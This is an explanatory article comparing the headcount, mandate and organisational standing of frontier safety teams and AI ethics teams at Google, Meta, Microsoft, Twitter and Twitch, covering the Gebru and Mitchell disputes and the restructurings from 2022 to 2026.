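# Unequal Status and Resources of Safety and Ethics Staff within AI Companies

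## Who are the safety staff and the ethics staff in an AI company?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) employ people to keep it from doing harm. At the largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind), two groups do most of this work on the AI systems themselves. Frontier safety staff study severe risks from the most capable models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or developers losing control of it. Ethics staff study fairness, discrimination, misuse and effects on society, and their teams have different names at different companies (responsible AI, responsible innovation, AI ethics, societal impacts). Since about 2022, staff and outside critics have argued over whether employers have built up frontier safety teams and cut back ethics teams.

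A separate department, usually called trust and safety, handles abuse of a company's products, such as fraud, harassment and illegal content. Some ethics staff work in that department, which makes them harder to count.

### What each group does

The clearest definitions of the two groups come from their academic fields. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. They defined ethics research as work on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. They defined safety research as work on aligning highly capable systems (making them pursue what their developers intend), interpreting their inner workings, or securing them against misuse and catastrophe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*,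 compared 3,555 papers and found that ethics researchers have long worked on injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers mostly try to anticipate what more capable systems might do.

The methods differ too. Silva and Oduro recorded what kinds of method and evidence each paper used, and a paper could count under several.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
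|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Training probably explains part of this. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields. Those with a technical focus tended to value research on human subjects less and worked across disciplines less often. About 71% of the sample were academics, so the result applies only loosely to company staff.

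Conference papers also underrepresent some of the work that frontier safety staff do. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt with dangerous capabilities, biological risk, deception by models or methods of controlling them, although these topics are close to the centre of what companies say their safety staff do. Much safety research never goes through a conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to add preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to get a reasonable sample.

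Job advertisements show more of the daily work. In *Chemist*, an advertisement for a twelve-month post, Google DeepMind seeks someone with a doctorate in synthetic organic chemistry and at least two years' further research experience. The chemist plays the part of someone trying to make a chemical weapon and questions the model about the steps where such a person would get stuck: obtaining the precursor chemicals, carrying out the synthesis, and turning the product into a weapon. The chemist then judges whether the model's answers would get anyone past these obstacles, which takes expertise because a fluent recipe can still be wrong. The findings go to the engineers who build safeguards and the executives who decide on release. Some of those engineers work in a frontier safety mitigation team, which Google DeepMind places within the safety team for Gemini, its main family of models.

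For ethics staff the nearest equivalent is a fairness audit, in which the auditor checks whether a system treats demographic groups differently and then looks for the cause. Suppose a face-recognition product makes mistakes on 44 of 1,000 test photographs, or 4.4%. The auditor splits the photographs by skin tone and finds that the product gets 9 of the 900 pictures of lighter-skinned people wrong (1%) and 35 of the 100 pictures of darker-skinned people wrong (35%), a gap hidden by the overall error rate. These numbers are invented, but the gap is realistic. A 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, described in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, found that facial-recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time and was almost always right about white men.

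The auditor must next work out whether the fault lies in the training data, the model or the way people use the product, and then persuade the product team to fix it. Nobody has settled how small a gap is acceptable. One ethics worker interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) said engineers wanted a target, such as 80% or 85%, but often there was none to give.

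Ethics staff come from a range of disciplines. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) collected 79 job advertisements from 2020 to 2022. The largest group, 24, were for technical researchers, mostly with doctorates in computer science or a related field. Another 14 were for researchers in law, philosophy or the social sciences, and the rest included jobs for data scientists, engineers, policy analysts and managers.

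### How the teams arose

Corporate ethics teams grew out of public anger at technology firms, which the press was calling the "techlash" by 2018. Ali and colleagues trace this anger to events such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which involved the misuse of Facebook users' data, and to the spread of disinformation online. The US Congress then summoned executives to testify. Companies published ethical principles and hired people to apply them. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) called these employees "ethics owners" and noted that the hiring followed years of largely fruitless outside pressure. Critics soon dismissed much of this as "ethics washing", a show of concern for the sake of reputation.

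Much of the early work depended on individual enthusiasts. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. In the earlier studies, staff who tested for fairness mostly improvised, often after a public embarrassment. Studies from 2023 onward more often described set procedures and specialised posts. This doesn't fit well with a simple account of decline after 2022, but the review covers industry at large, including banks and health care, and contains little about the few companies at the frontier.

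Frontier safety teams have a different origin. According to Bo and colleagues, the field took shape from the mid-2010s around the problem of alignment, and drew on warnings by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that a machine with general intelligence could threaten human existence. This research became part of companies' routine work when developers adopted frontier safety frameworks, policies in which a company names dangerous capabilities, typically help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control, and commits to extra safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Companies need staff to test whether models have crossed these thresholds. Silva and Oduro point out that most of the frameworks set no such threshold for discrimination.

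### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led the Ethical AI team in Google Brain, one of the company's research divisions. Gebru, four Google colleagues and several outside academics had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models, which now run chatbots. MIT Technology Review (2020) obtained the draft from one of the outside co-authors. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She was no longer at Google by early December.

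Google's account comes from an email to staff by Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, which Platformer printed in full. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although the rules required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers. According to Dean, the reviewers then found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He wrote that Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met certain conditions, including naming everyone consulted in the review, and that Google had accepted her resignation.

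Gebru gave a different account in an email to an internal group for women researchers, also published in Platformer. She wrote that she had alerted the public relations and policy staff before drafting began, had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers, and had then heard nothing substantive for two months. She said a manager called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered a retraction, and that the criticisms were in a confidential document that her own manager could only read aloud to her. She urged colleagues to stop writing papers about diversity because nobody in charge would take responsibility for the results. Google reportedly objected to the email as unfit for a manager. Gebru denied having resigned. In a tweet that Information Age reproduced, she said she had asked for simple conditions and promised to reply after her holiday.

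The two sides nearly agree on the sequence of events. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020), Gebru had told a vice-president that without more discussion she would plan to resign after a transition period. Dean's email mentions an end date still to be worked out, but it also announces that she had already left. This supports Gebru on the narrow point that Google chose the day she left. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the paper's faults were the real reason for blocking it.

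More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for how the episode had made staff feel, and Gebru accused him of casting her as an "angry Black woman", The Next Web (2020) reported. Mitchell, meanwhile, used software to search her emails for signs that Google had discriminated against Gebru. The company locked her out of its network in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies several times, including by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Mitchell had described the search herself, so the dispute was about its purpose. She believed racism and sexism were behind Gebru's firing, and her union feared retaliation, according to Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead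 of its A.I. ethics research group*.

None of these accounts involves frontier safety staff. The conflict was between ethics researchers and their managers, and it first led to distrust of employers. Many of the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru as proof of what could happen to people who spoke out, especially those from marginalised groups. Distrust of the safety camp came later. Gebru became a prominent critic of the AI safety movement, and in 2024 she and Émile Torres traced its ideas to eugenics. When a journalist asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about the risks her paper had raised, he answered that machines overtaking humans were a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro quote his reply as typical of a field that treats harm to other people as less important than its own fears.

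### Where the boundary blurs

Marian Croak, the Google vice-president who took over the company's ethics teams the day before Mitchell's dismissal, asked in a video quoted by Fortune, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" Company organisation charts do not clearly separate the two. The team that advertised for a chemist to test for weapons also sought a psychologist, in Google DeepMind's *Senior Psychologist*, to study how chatbots affect people's minds, especially children's. Some of the advertisements for technical researchers that Rismani and Moon gathered listed fairness alongside safety and alignment. Safety and ethics researchers also share concerns about opaque systems and weak oversight.

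Misuse is the hardest kind of harm to classify. Frontier safety staff handle the risk that a model helps someone with a nerve agent, while either ethics staff or trust and safety staff might handle a tool for making fake sexual images of a classmate. Classifying staff by the harm they study works better than classifying them by team name, but outsiders seldom know how many people on a mixed team do each job.

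### What to compare, and how far the evidence reaches

Four resources largely determine what either group can do: headcount, pay, compute and access to leadership. Pay includes salary, bonus and shares in the company. Compute is processing power, mostly on specialised chips, which a team needs to train or thoroughly test a large model. Access to leadership covers both the reporting line, meaning the chain of managers between a team and the chief executive, and any formal power to delay or stop a release. A group can have plenty of one resource and little of another, so a rise in headcount alone is weak evidence that it can do more.

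Companies seldom publish these figures by team, and much of what outsiders know comes from unnamed staff. In 2021, an anonymous source told Bloomberg that the vice-president in the Gebru dispute would no longer oversee the ethics researchers, while Croak's video announced only the new appointment. Such sources can reveal changes that an employer would rather not publicize, but they tend to know only their own team's view, and people with a grievance have more reason to call a reporter. A cut reported by several independent sources is credible, but one source's explanation of why executives made it is less reliable.

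Company statements are most useful on formal structure. On its page *Responsibility & Safety*, Google DeepMind names two internal review bodies, one led by co-founder Shane Legg, and it is unlikely to be wrong about who chairs them. But readers can't learn from a list of committees how often either one has changed a launch. Company statements are less useful on disputed departures, because an employer can give its reasons without releasing the evidence, as Google did with Mitchell.

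Job advertisements show what a company wants, and often the team and a range of base pay, but not whether anyone filled the post or how many colleagues left that month. The stated qualifications can also mislead. The advertisements Rismani and Moon read for managers of ethics programmes mainly listed technical degrees, but most of the five managers they interviewed had finished their studies in fields such as philosophy, media studies or policy.

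Interview studies give the most detail about how the work is done, but their samples are small and selective. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, four of whom did not work on responsible AI. Many of the others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. This could bias the findings in either direction, since both contented and frightened people have reasons to stay silent. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, of which only nine included anyone from Asia, and those with interviews averaged 27 participants. Some of the researchers also work for the companies under study. Five of the nine who wrote that review are at Microsoft Research, and one of Ali's three co-authors is at Google. Their positions probably help them get people to talk, but are a reason for some caution when they study their own employer.

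## Which ethics teams were cut or broken up after 2022?

Between September 2022 and November 2023, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and Twitch (Amazon's live-streaming service) closed or broke up five ethics teams. The teams were small, with about 115 members in total at their largest. Most of the members at Meta and Microsoft moved to other jobs in the same company.

Three different things can happen to an ethics team, though press reports often treated all five cases as cuts. In a layoff, people lose their jobs. In a transfer, they join another team and stay employed. Staff lose their mandate when they are no longer assigned to look for harm, or when they can no longer make anyone act on what they find. A company can take away that mandate without reducing headcount, for example by moving an ethicist to a product team and giving her ordinary design work.

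| Team | Size before | Size after | What happened to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | About two dozen | None from September 2022 | Mostly transfers |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Nearly 40 at its peak | About 25 in October 2023, none from November | Some layoffs, then transfers |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | 18 | 1 in November 2022 | Layoffs |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020 | About 7 in October 2022, none from March 2023 | Mostly transfers, then layoffs |
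| Twitch, responsible AI | "A handful" | None from March 2023 | Layoffs |

### Meta

Margaret Stewart, a vice-president at Meta, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to find possible harms to society in the company's products. Its engineers and ethics specialists consulted users, academics and outside privacy experts, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). For example, the team advised Facebook Dating not to include a filter for race, PC Gamer noted, citing the Wall Street Journal's report of the team's closure.

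Meta told the Journal that it remained committed to the team's aims. According to a CNET article carried in APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*, a spokesman said most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, though they were not guaranteed jobs. Six months later, Meta said that most were still at the company and worked directly with product teams, Bove (2023) reported in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*. Meta was cutting costs when it closed the team, after its first fall in revenue as a public company, but the closure can't have saved much if most of the two dozen members kept their jobs.

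Meta's Responsible AI team, a separate group, started in 2020 with 30 people, grew to nearly 40 and had shrunk to about 25 by October 2023, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, citing Business Insider. The Daily Upside's *Meta Stamps Out its Responsible AI Team* put the fall at half, citing the same reporting, but a drop from 40 to 25 is closer to two-fifths. The team published more than 20 "system cards", which explain to the public how AI systems choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram.

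The Responsible AI team's mandate narrowed well before Meta dissolved the team. In June 2022 Meta (2022) announced a "decentralized" structure for its whole AI organisation. Responsible AI merged with a social impact team and then lost staff. Under Esteban Arcaute, its engineering lead, it turned towards legal compliance, which one insider described as making sure Meta didn't break laws or get sued again. Jerome Pesenti, who had run Meta's AI group, thought the change reasonable but acknowledged that not everyone welcomed it. His view has some merit, because a product team can ignore a legal duty less easily than an ethical principle, but compliance staff mostly deal with harms that a law already covers.

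In November 2023 Meta split up what remained. Verdict, citing The Information, reported that most members moved to the group building generative AI products and the rest to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company, and that the change would help Meta expand this work as its needs grew. Cost is a weaker explanation here than in 2022, because Meta had just reported its most profitable quarter in two years, as The Daily Upside pointed out. A shift of staff towards generative AI fits the facts better.

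### Twitter

Rumman Chowdhury, an engineering director, led Twitter's machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability team, known as META. The team had run a "bias bounty", which offered prizes to outsiders who could demonstrate bias in the company's algorithms. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off Chowdhury and all but one of her 18-person team in November, according to a Washington Post report that Prasashan reposted. Gizmodo found Twitter posts from about half a dozen members announcing their own layoffs.

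Musk cut about three-quarters of Twitter's workforce. At that rate, four or five of the team's 18 members would have stayed. The team was too small for the difference to prove that he singled it out, but its members had expected him to. Business Insider reported that six former employees told Wired they had hurried to publish internal studies on disinformation and AI ethics before the sale went through. Chowdhury partly blamed politics, saying in an interview excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023) that people mistook ethics work, which was scientific, for part of a "woke liberal agenda." Twitter gave reporters no explanation.

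Researchers elsewhere valued the team's publications, and one told WIRED that he had taught them in his classes. But Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, said it was hard to tell from outside whether the team had had any impact within Twitter. The layoffs clearly ended a research programme, though it is much less certain that they also removed a check on the company's products.

### Microsoft

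Microsoft's closure is the best documented of these, because a reporter obtained a recording of a manager explaining the decision to his staff. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and the team that was closed, Ethics and Society, helped designers apply them. A former member recalled that colleagues would read the office's principles and not know how they applied to their own product, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team's engineers, designers and philosophers had created a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which product designers imagined the harm a system might do. By 2022 the team was studying the risks of building OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products.

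The team had about 30 people in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven. Platformer gave no figure for the months just before the reorganisation, so some of the decline may have come earlier. John Montgomery, corporate vice-president of AI, then met the team and said that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the company.

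One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that Microsoft's negative effects on society were significant and had always worried the team. "I don't think I will," he replied, adding that the pressures remained the same and that staff did not have his view of them. When they asked about the team's future, he said it was "evolving" and would not disappear, but product teams would do more of the work and the central hub less. Most members transferred elsewhere within Microsoft. Those who stayed found they were too few to carry out their plans, and on 6 March 2023 Montgomery told them on a video call that the company was closing the team after all.

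A dispute over Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written prompts, gives some idea of the team's influence. In a 2022 memo, its members reported that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. They warned of damage to artists' incomes and to Microsoft's brand, and suggested blocking the names of living artists or setting up a marketplace for the work of artists whose names people searched for. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. The team could evidently get its concerns heard, but it could not make Microsoft adopt its remedies.

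Microsoft defended the closure in May 2023. Natasha Crampton, head of the Office of Responsible AI, wrote in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that the final step had affected seven people. She said the company had earlier moved other members into user research and design teams, and had invested in the team responsible for the service that sells access to OpenAI's models. According to Crampton, Microsoft's experience of which structures worked best had guided the decision. Montgomery had told his staff that the reason was the hurry to ship, and both explanations could be true. His account is probably better evidence of motive because he gave it in private, though he may have blamed his superiors because it made the bad news easier to deliver.

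Crampton also wrote that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time, and that the number had grown since 2017. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) supports her claim of growth. It gives a total of over 400 at the end of 2023, more than half of them full time, an increase of about 58 people in six months. Full-time staff rose by more, from 129 to over 200, so the number working on responsible AI only part time must have fallen.

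Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that the additional members included existing employees as well as new hires. More than 50 people became "Responsible AI Champions" during 2023, a role that managers assign to employees in their own part of the business. Microsoft also added full-time staff to build central tools, to attack its own models in search of weaknesses such as stereotyping and security flaws (red teaming), and to judge whether products were ready for launch. These jobs matter, but they differ from the early design work that Ethics and Society did. The company's reply is therefore accurate but only partly answers its former employees, because its total grew while that work lost its dedicated team.

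The total has also drawn criticism from people who worry about severe risks. In *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, guessed that the 400 people, many of them part-time, amounted to 300 full-time posts, or at most about 4% of the company's AI workforce. It also complained that some of the work resembled market research and that Microsoft's report did not contain words such as "catastrophe" and "weapon". The estimate is rough because it combined a guess about hours with an outside firm's count of AI employees from a year earlier. Still, the complaint is a reason not to treat the growth in Microsoft's total as growth in frontier safety staff.

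### Twitch

In *Tech Firms are Laying Off Their AI Ethicists (Sigh)*, Nelson (2023) recounted from the Washington Post that women and people of colour had long complained of bias on Twitch, and that critics said its recommendation algorithms made matters worse. In 2022 Twitch set up a responsible AI team to examine those algorithms. The team's product manager asked streamers to fill in demographic surveys so the company could look for discrimination.

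Twitch laid off the "handful" of people on its ethics team in March 2023, when it cut about 400 of its 2,500 employees. A former member told the Washington Post that Twitch also moved others who had worked on ethics as part of their jobs to different topics, and called it "very much a step back". This is the clearest loss of mandate among the five cases because Twitch lost both the specialists and the part-time effort. Twitch declined to discuss its approach to AI and referred reporters to a post in which its chief executive blamed the economy for the layoffs.

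The economy explains why Twitch cut jobs but not why it cut these particular jobs. The company lost 16% of its staff. The trust and safety group that monitored abuse lost about 15%, according to former workers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023). Trust and safety therefore shrank about as much as the company did, while Twitch eliminated the ethics team entirely. Chowdhury thought employers saw AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center", and a small, new team is also easy to close.

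Cuts on this scale can go unnoticed at a company with no named ethics team. A former employee of Snap, which runs Snapchat, told the Post that layoffs in summer 2022 included one of the few people there working full time on fairness in machine learning, and derailed a new working group. Snap said that it had no dedicated AI ethics team but continued to invest in people who develop products safely and responsibly.

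### Is ethics work stronger when a company spreads it out?

Microsoft and Meta both answered their critics with an argument about organisation, which Crampton made most fully. She said no single team or discipline could uphold Microsoft's AI principles across the company. Microsoft had therefore given people in each business responsibility for the work, as it had done for privacy, security and accessibility. The argument has some force, because product designers make many of the choices that later cause harm, and a specialist who sits with them can question a choice before it becomes hard to undo. A central team of seven can advise on only a few products. Even Chowdhury, who had just lost her own team, told the Post that closer integration could have advantages if Microsoft and Meta were serious about it.

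Companies also decentralised AI teams that did not work on ethics. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta did this with its AI teams in general in 2022, and that Microsoft and Google had made similar moves earlier. But the article also notes that a central team can make it easier to share lessons and set standards while a technology is new. Generative AI was new in 2022, so this was a reason to keep a central ethics team when Microsoft and Meta were breaking theirs up.

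The main objection to moving ethicists into product teams is that those teams have other incentives. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their employer does not judge them mainly on privacy. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. An ethicist who joins such a team may report to a manager whose own evaluation suffers whenever the ethicist asks for a delay. The ethicist also loses daily contact with colleagues who might have noticed the same problem in another product.

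The companies' argument for spreading out their ethics specialists would be stronger if transferred staff still spent most of their time on ethics, could take an objection to someone outside the product team, and got products changed more often than before. It would be weaker if their new managers gave them other work, or if product teams began grading their own risks. Headcount figures cannot establish any of this. Twitter and Twitch do not test the argument, because they dismissed their specialists instead of spreading them across teams. Microsoft meets part of the standard, since it kept a central office and increased its full-time staff. The only evidence that members of Meta's Responsible Innovation team continued similar work is the company's own statement.

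### Staffing in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft now combines staff embedded in its divisions with central control. Each division has an executive accountable for responsible AI, a lead who runs the work day to day, and champions who help colleagues follow the rules, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The Office of Responsible AI sets policy and oversees the review of sensitive uses, such as systems that affect access to health care. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, along with more than 450 sensitive uses, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Its ethics work also includes a policy on emotional attachment to chatbots, with extra protection for young people.

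This is considerably more than a few scattered former ethicists, and it is the best evidence that spreading out ethics work does not necessarily end it. However, Microsoft's 2025 and 2026 reports on how it governs AI give no total for responsible AI staff, so nobody can extend the earlier series of 350 and 400. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the reviews changed a product.

Until 2025, human reviewers at Meta had to check changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, children and public debate, and approve them before they reached users. Many of these reviewers would count as privacy or trust and safety staff, but they did similar work to the company's old Responsible Innovation team. Internal documents obtained by NPR set out a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant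 decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the system's decisions, and that people would still handle novel and complex issues. According to Allyn and Bond, however, the documents also covered possible automation in AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Krieger accepted that Meta could streamline its reviews, but said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking that missed significant risks. Privacy teams might also lose their authority to delay launches, according to reporting by The Information cited in EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing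 human oversight*.

At first this was a loss of mandate without announced layoffs. Then, in October 2025, Meta cut an undisclosed number of jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance and privacy, explained the cuts by saying that technology could now handle routine reviews. Meta also laid off 600 people from its AI division that week.

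The 2025 plan made an exception for the European Union, where Meta's Irish headquarters kept control of decisions about products and user data. EU law requires large platforms to police themselves more strictly than American law does. The human reviewers thus seem to have kept their mandate best where a regulator could demand it, which somewhat supports Pesenti's view that a turn towards compliance was reasonable.

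## What happened to the two groups at Google?

Google has employed both groups for years, so it offers the closest comparison within a single company. Its main frontier safety team nearly doubled in size between the start of 2023 and August 2024. In January 2024, Google broke up its best-known ethics review team, reportedly without layoffs. In August 2026, news emerged that it would move about 90 people who worked on safety and ethics from Google DeepMind to the division that handles lobbying.

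Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. DeepMind presented the two groups side by side on an old web page, *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*. Its technical safety teams worked on making AI systems reliable, while ethicists and policy researchers in a unit called Ethics & Society studied how technical advances would affect the public.

Google had other ethics researchers in Google Research, including the team that Gebru and Mitchell led until their disputed departures. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described Marian Croak's appointment to run the ethics teams as an attempt to stabilise them. Fortune (2023) reported that in April 2023 Google took the Brain division out of Google Research and merged it with DeepMind because it feared falling behind in AI. Demis Hassabis became chief executive of the combined laboratory.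 Some responsible AI teams stayed in Google Research for another year, outside the laboratory that was building Google's main models.

### The Responsible Innovation team

Google's Responsible Innovation team checked internal projects against the AI Principles, the company's published rules for its own use of AI. The team had about 30 members and covered all of Google's core services. BTW Media, a technology news site, reported that the team did more than 500 reviews in 2023, which is about two every working day.

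The team belonged to the Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of the global affairs division. Meta's Responsible AI team had also turned towards compliance, but it focused on legal requirements, while Google's reviewers applied the company's own principles. Those principles could in theory rule out a legal project, but it is unclear how often they did.

In January 2024 Jen Gennai, the team's founder and leader, left suddenly. Chen (2024) reported for the same site, in *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*, that Google moved 90% of the members to trust and safety and kept the other 10% in place. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* gives a matching account, though both may rest on the same original reporting. Sara Tangdall, the lead ethics specialist for the AI Principles, also left in January and joined the software company Salesforce.

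Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesman, said the change would bring responsible AI work into an established trust and safety programme and expand it across the company. BTW Media reported that he would not say who would handle future reviews, and that staff were also unsure. Google reorganises often, but it had mostly left this team alone until then.

Gabriel's explanation is plausible. Trust and safety was also part of global affairs, so the reviewers stayed in the same division and gained colleagues who had worked across many products. But trust and safety staff mainly fight abuse, and a product can do harm without anyone abusing it. Suppose a tool for screening job applicants works as designed and no customer misuses it, but it gives older people lower scores. A reviewer looking for unfair effects should catch this, but one looking for fraud and harassment might not.

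The reported percentages imply that about 27 people moved and about three stayed. To match the 2023 total of reviews, each of the three would have had to finish more than three a week. Either trust and safety took over most of the work, or Google did less of it.

Some of the work continued. Experts still review AI launches under the AI Principles, which Google revised in 2025, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Applications go through central risk reviews, and a team that attacks Google's systems to find harmful content completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Those exercises can't be compared with the 500 reviews of 2023, because trying to provoke a bad answer from a system is different work from judging whether Google should build it. As at Microsoft, Google can point to growth in testing, but former members of the closed team could fairly reply that testing was not their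 job.

### Ethics researchers join Google DeepMind

In April 2024 Google moved some of its ethics staff, the Responsible AI teams in Google Research, to Google DeepMind to put them "closer to where the models are built and scaled" (*Building for our AI future*). Google said it had also recently moved other responsibility teams to trust and safety, where it was investing more in testing, and that the changes made it clearer who was accountable.

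The transfer probably helped the researchers, because they could now raise objections early, as specialists placed in product teams can. They may have had little success in changing the models after the move. Still, the transfer does not fit the claim that Google simply pushed ethics staff aside after 2022.

### The AGI Safety and Alignment Team

Most of what outsiders know about Google's frontier safety staff concerns the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the team as the main group at Google DeepMind working directly on technical ways to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival.

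The team announced in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. When a reader asked how many people that meant, the reply was that any figure from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted. The range excluded staff working on the safety of current products or on making models resist attack.

Shah and Farquhar give no headcount for July 2026, when the team was recruiting, but they describe a larger role. In 2024 the team did much of the work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. By 2026 that work involved "a huge number of teams across Google", so the team's size is no longer a good measure of how many people work on severe risks.

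The team's research has also moved closer to Google's products. The team used to avoid Gemini's everyday problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. It changed course because current models now look similar to the ones that might soon speed up AI research, so progress on current models is more likely to carry over. Some members now work with the Gemini teams to change how Google trains its models.

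Other members have worked with Google's security staff to build monitoring into AI agents that the company uses internally. The team also helped add "probes" to Google's products. A probe is a small program that checks a model's internal activity, rather than its written answer, for signs of misuse. Shah and Farquhar say adding probes is complex because it affects many parts of the system that runs the model. They credit the framework with getting Google to start this work well before it was needed.

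They have an interest in presenting the team as influential, especially while they are recruiting. Their broader claims are hard to check, such as the claim to have changed how other researchers regard the reasoning that models write out before answering. Their claims about particular products are more convincing, since colleagues at Google would notice if they were false. Google's published safety assessment of Gemini 3 Pro used the team's tests of whether a model can act covertly and how well it understands its own situation.

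Influence over models didn't always bring influence over company policy. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes his failed attempt to stop a deal with the Pentagon.

The third version of the framework added harmful manipulation, a subject that ethics staff might also study. Shah and Farquhar credit a partner team with evaluating it. Google defines the threshold as the ability to manipulate users systematically and substantially in conversation, in ways that someone could misuse to cause severe harm. A harm to users can therefore get a formal threshold at Google if it is severe enough. A chatbot that gives slightly worse advice to one ethnic group would probably not qualify, even if it did so millions of times.

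### How the headcounts compare

The team's growth rates of 39% and 37% compound to roughly 90% (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90) over the 20 months or so to August 2024. It therefore began with about 16 members if it ended with 30, or about 26 if it ended with 50, an increase of between 14 and 24 people.

These figures are approximate. The team calculated the growth rates using one definition of who belonged to it, though it expected other definitions to give similar results. Some of the new members may also have come from elsewhere in Google, particularly since the company merged its two main laboratories in 2023.

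On the ethics side, the answer depends on what one counts.

| What is counted | Frontier safety staff | Ethics staff |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the best-known team | From about 16–26 (start of 2023) to 30–50 (August 2024) | From about 30 to about 3 (January 2024) |
| Jobs at Google | 14–24 more on that team | No reported layoffs, two known departures |
| Everyone doing related work | Many teams by 2026, no total | Hundreds more on AI oversight in 2024, trend unknown |
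| Place in the company, spring 2024 | Google DeepMind | Researchers moved to Google DeepMind, most reviewers to trust and safety |

The contrast is greatest in the first row, where the safety team nearly doubled while the ethics team lost nine-tenths of its members. This comparison is fair if the question is whether each group had its own team with a clear purpose. In terms of jobs, the safety team still grew, but the ethics side lost only Gennai and Tangdall, and Google may have replaced them.

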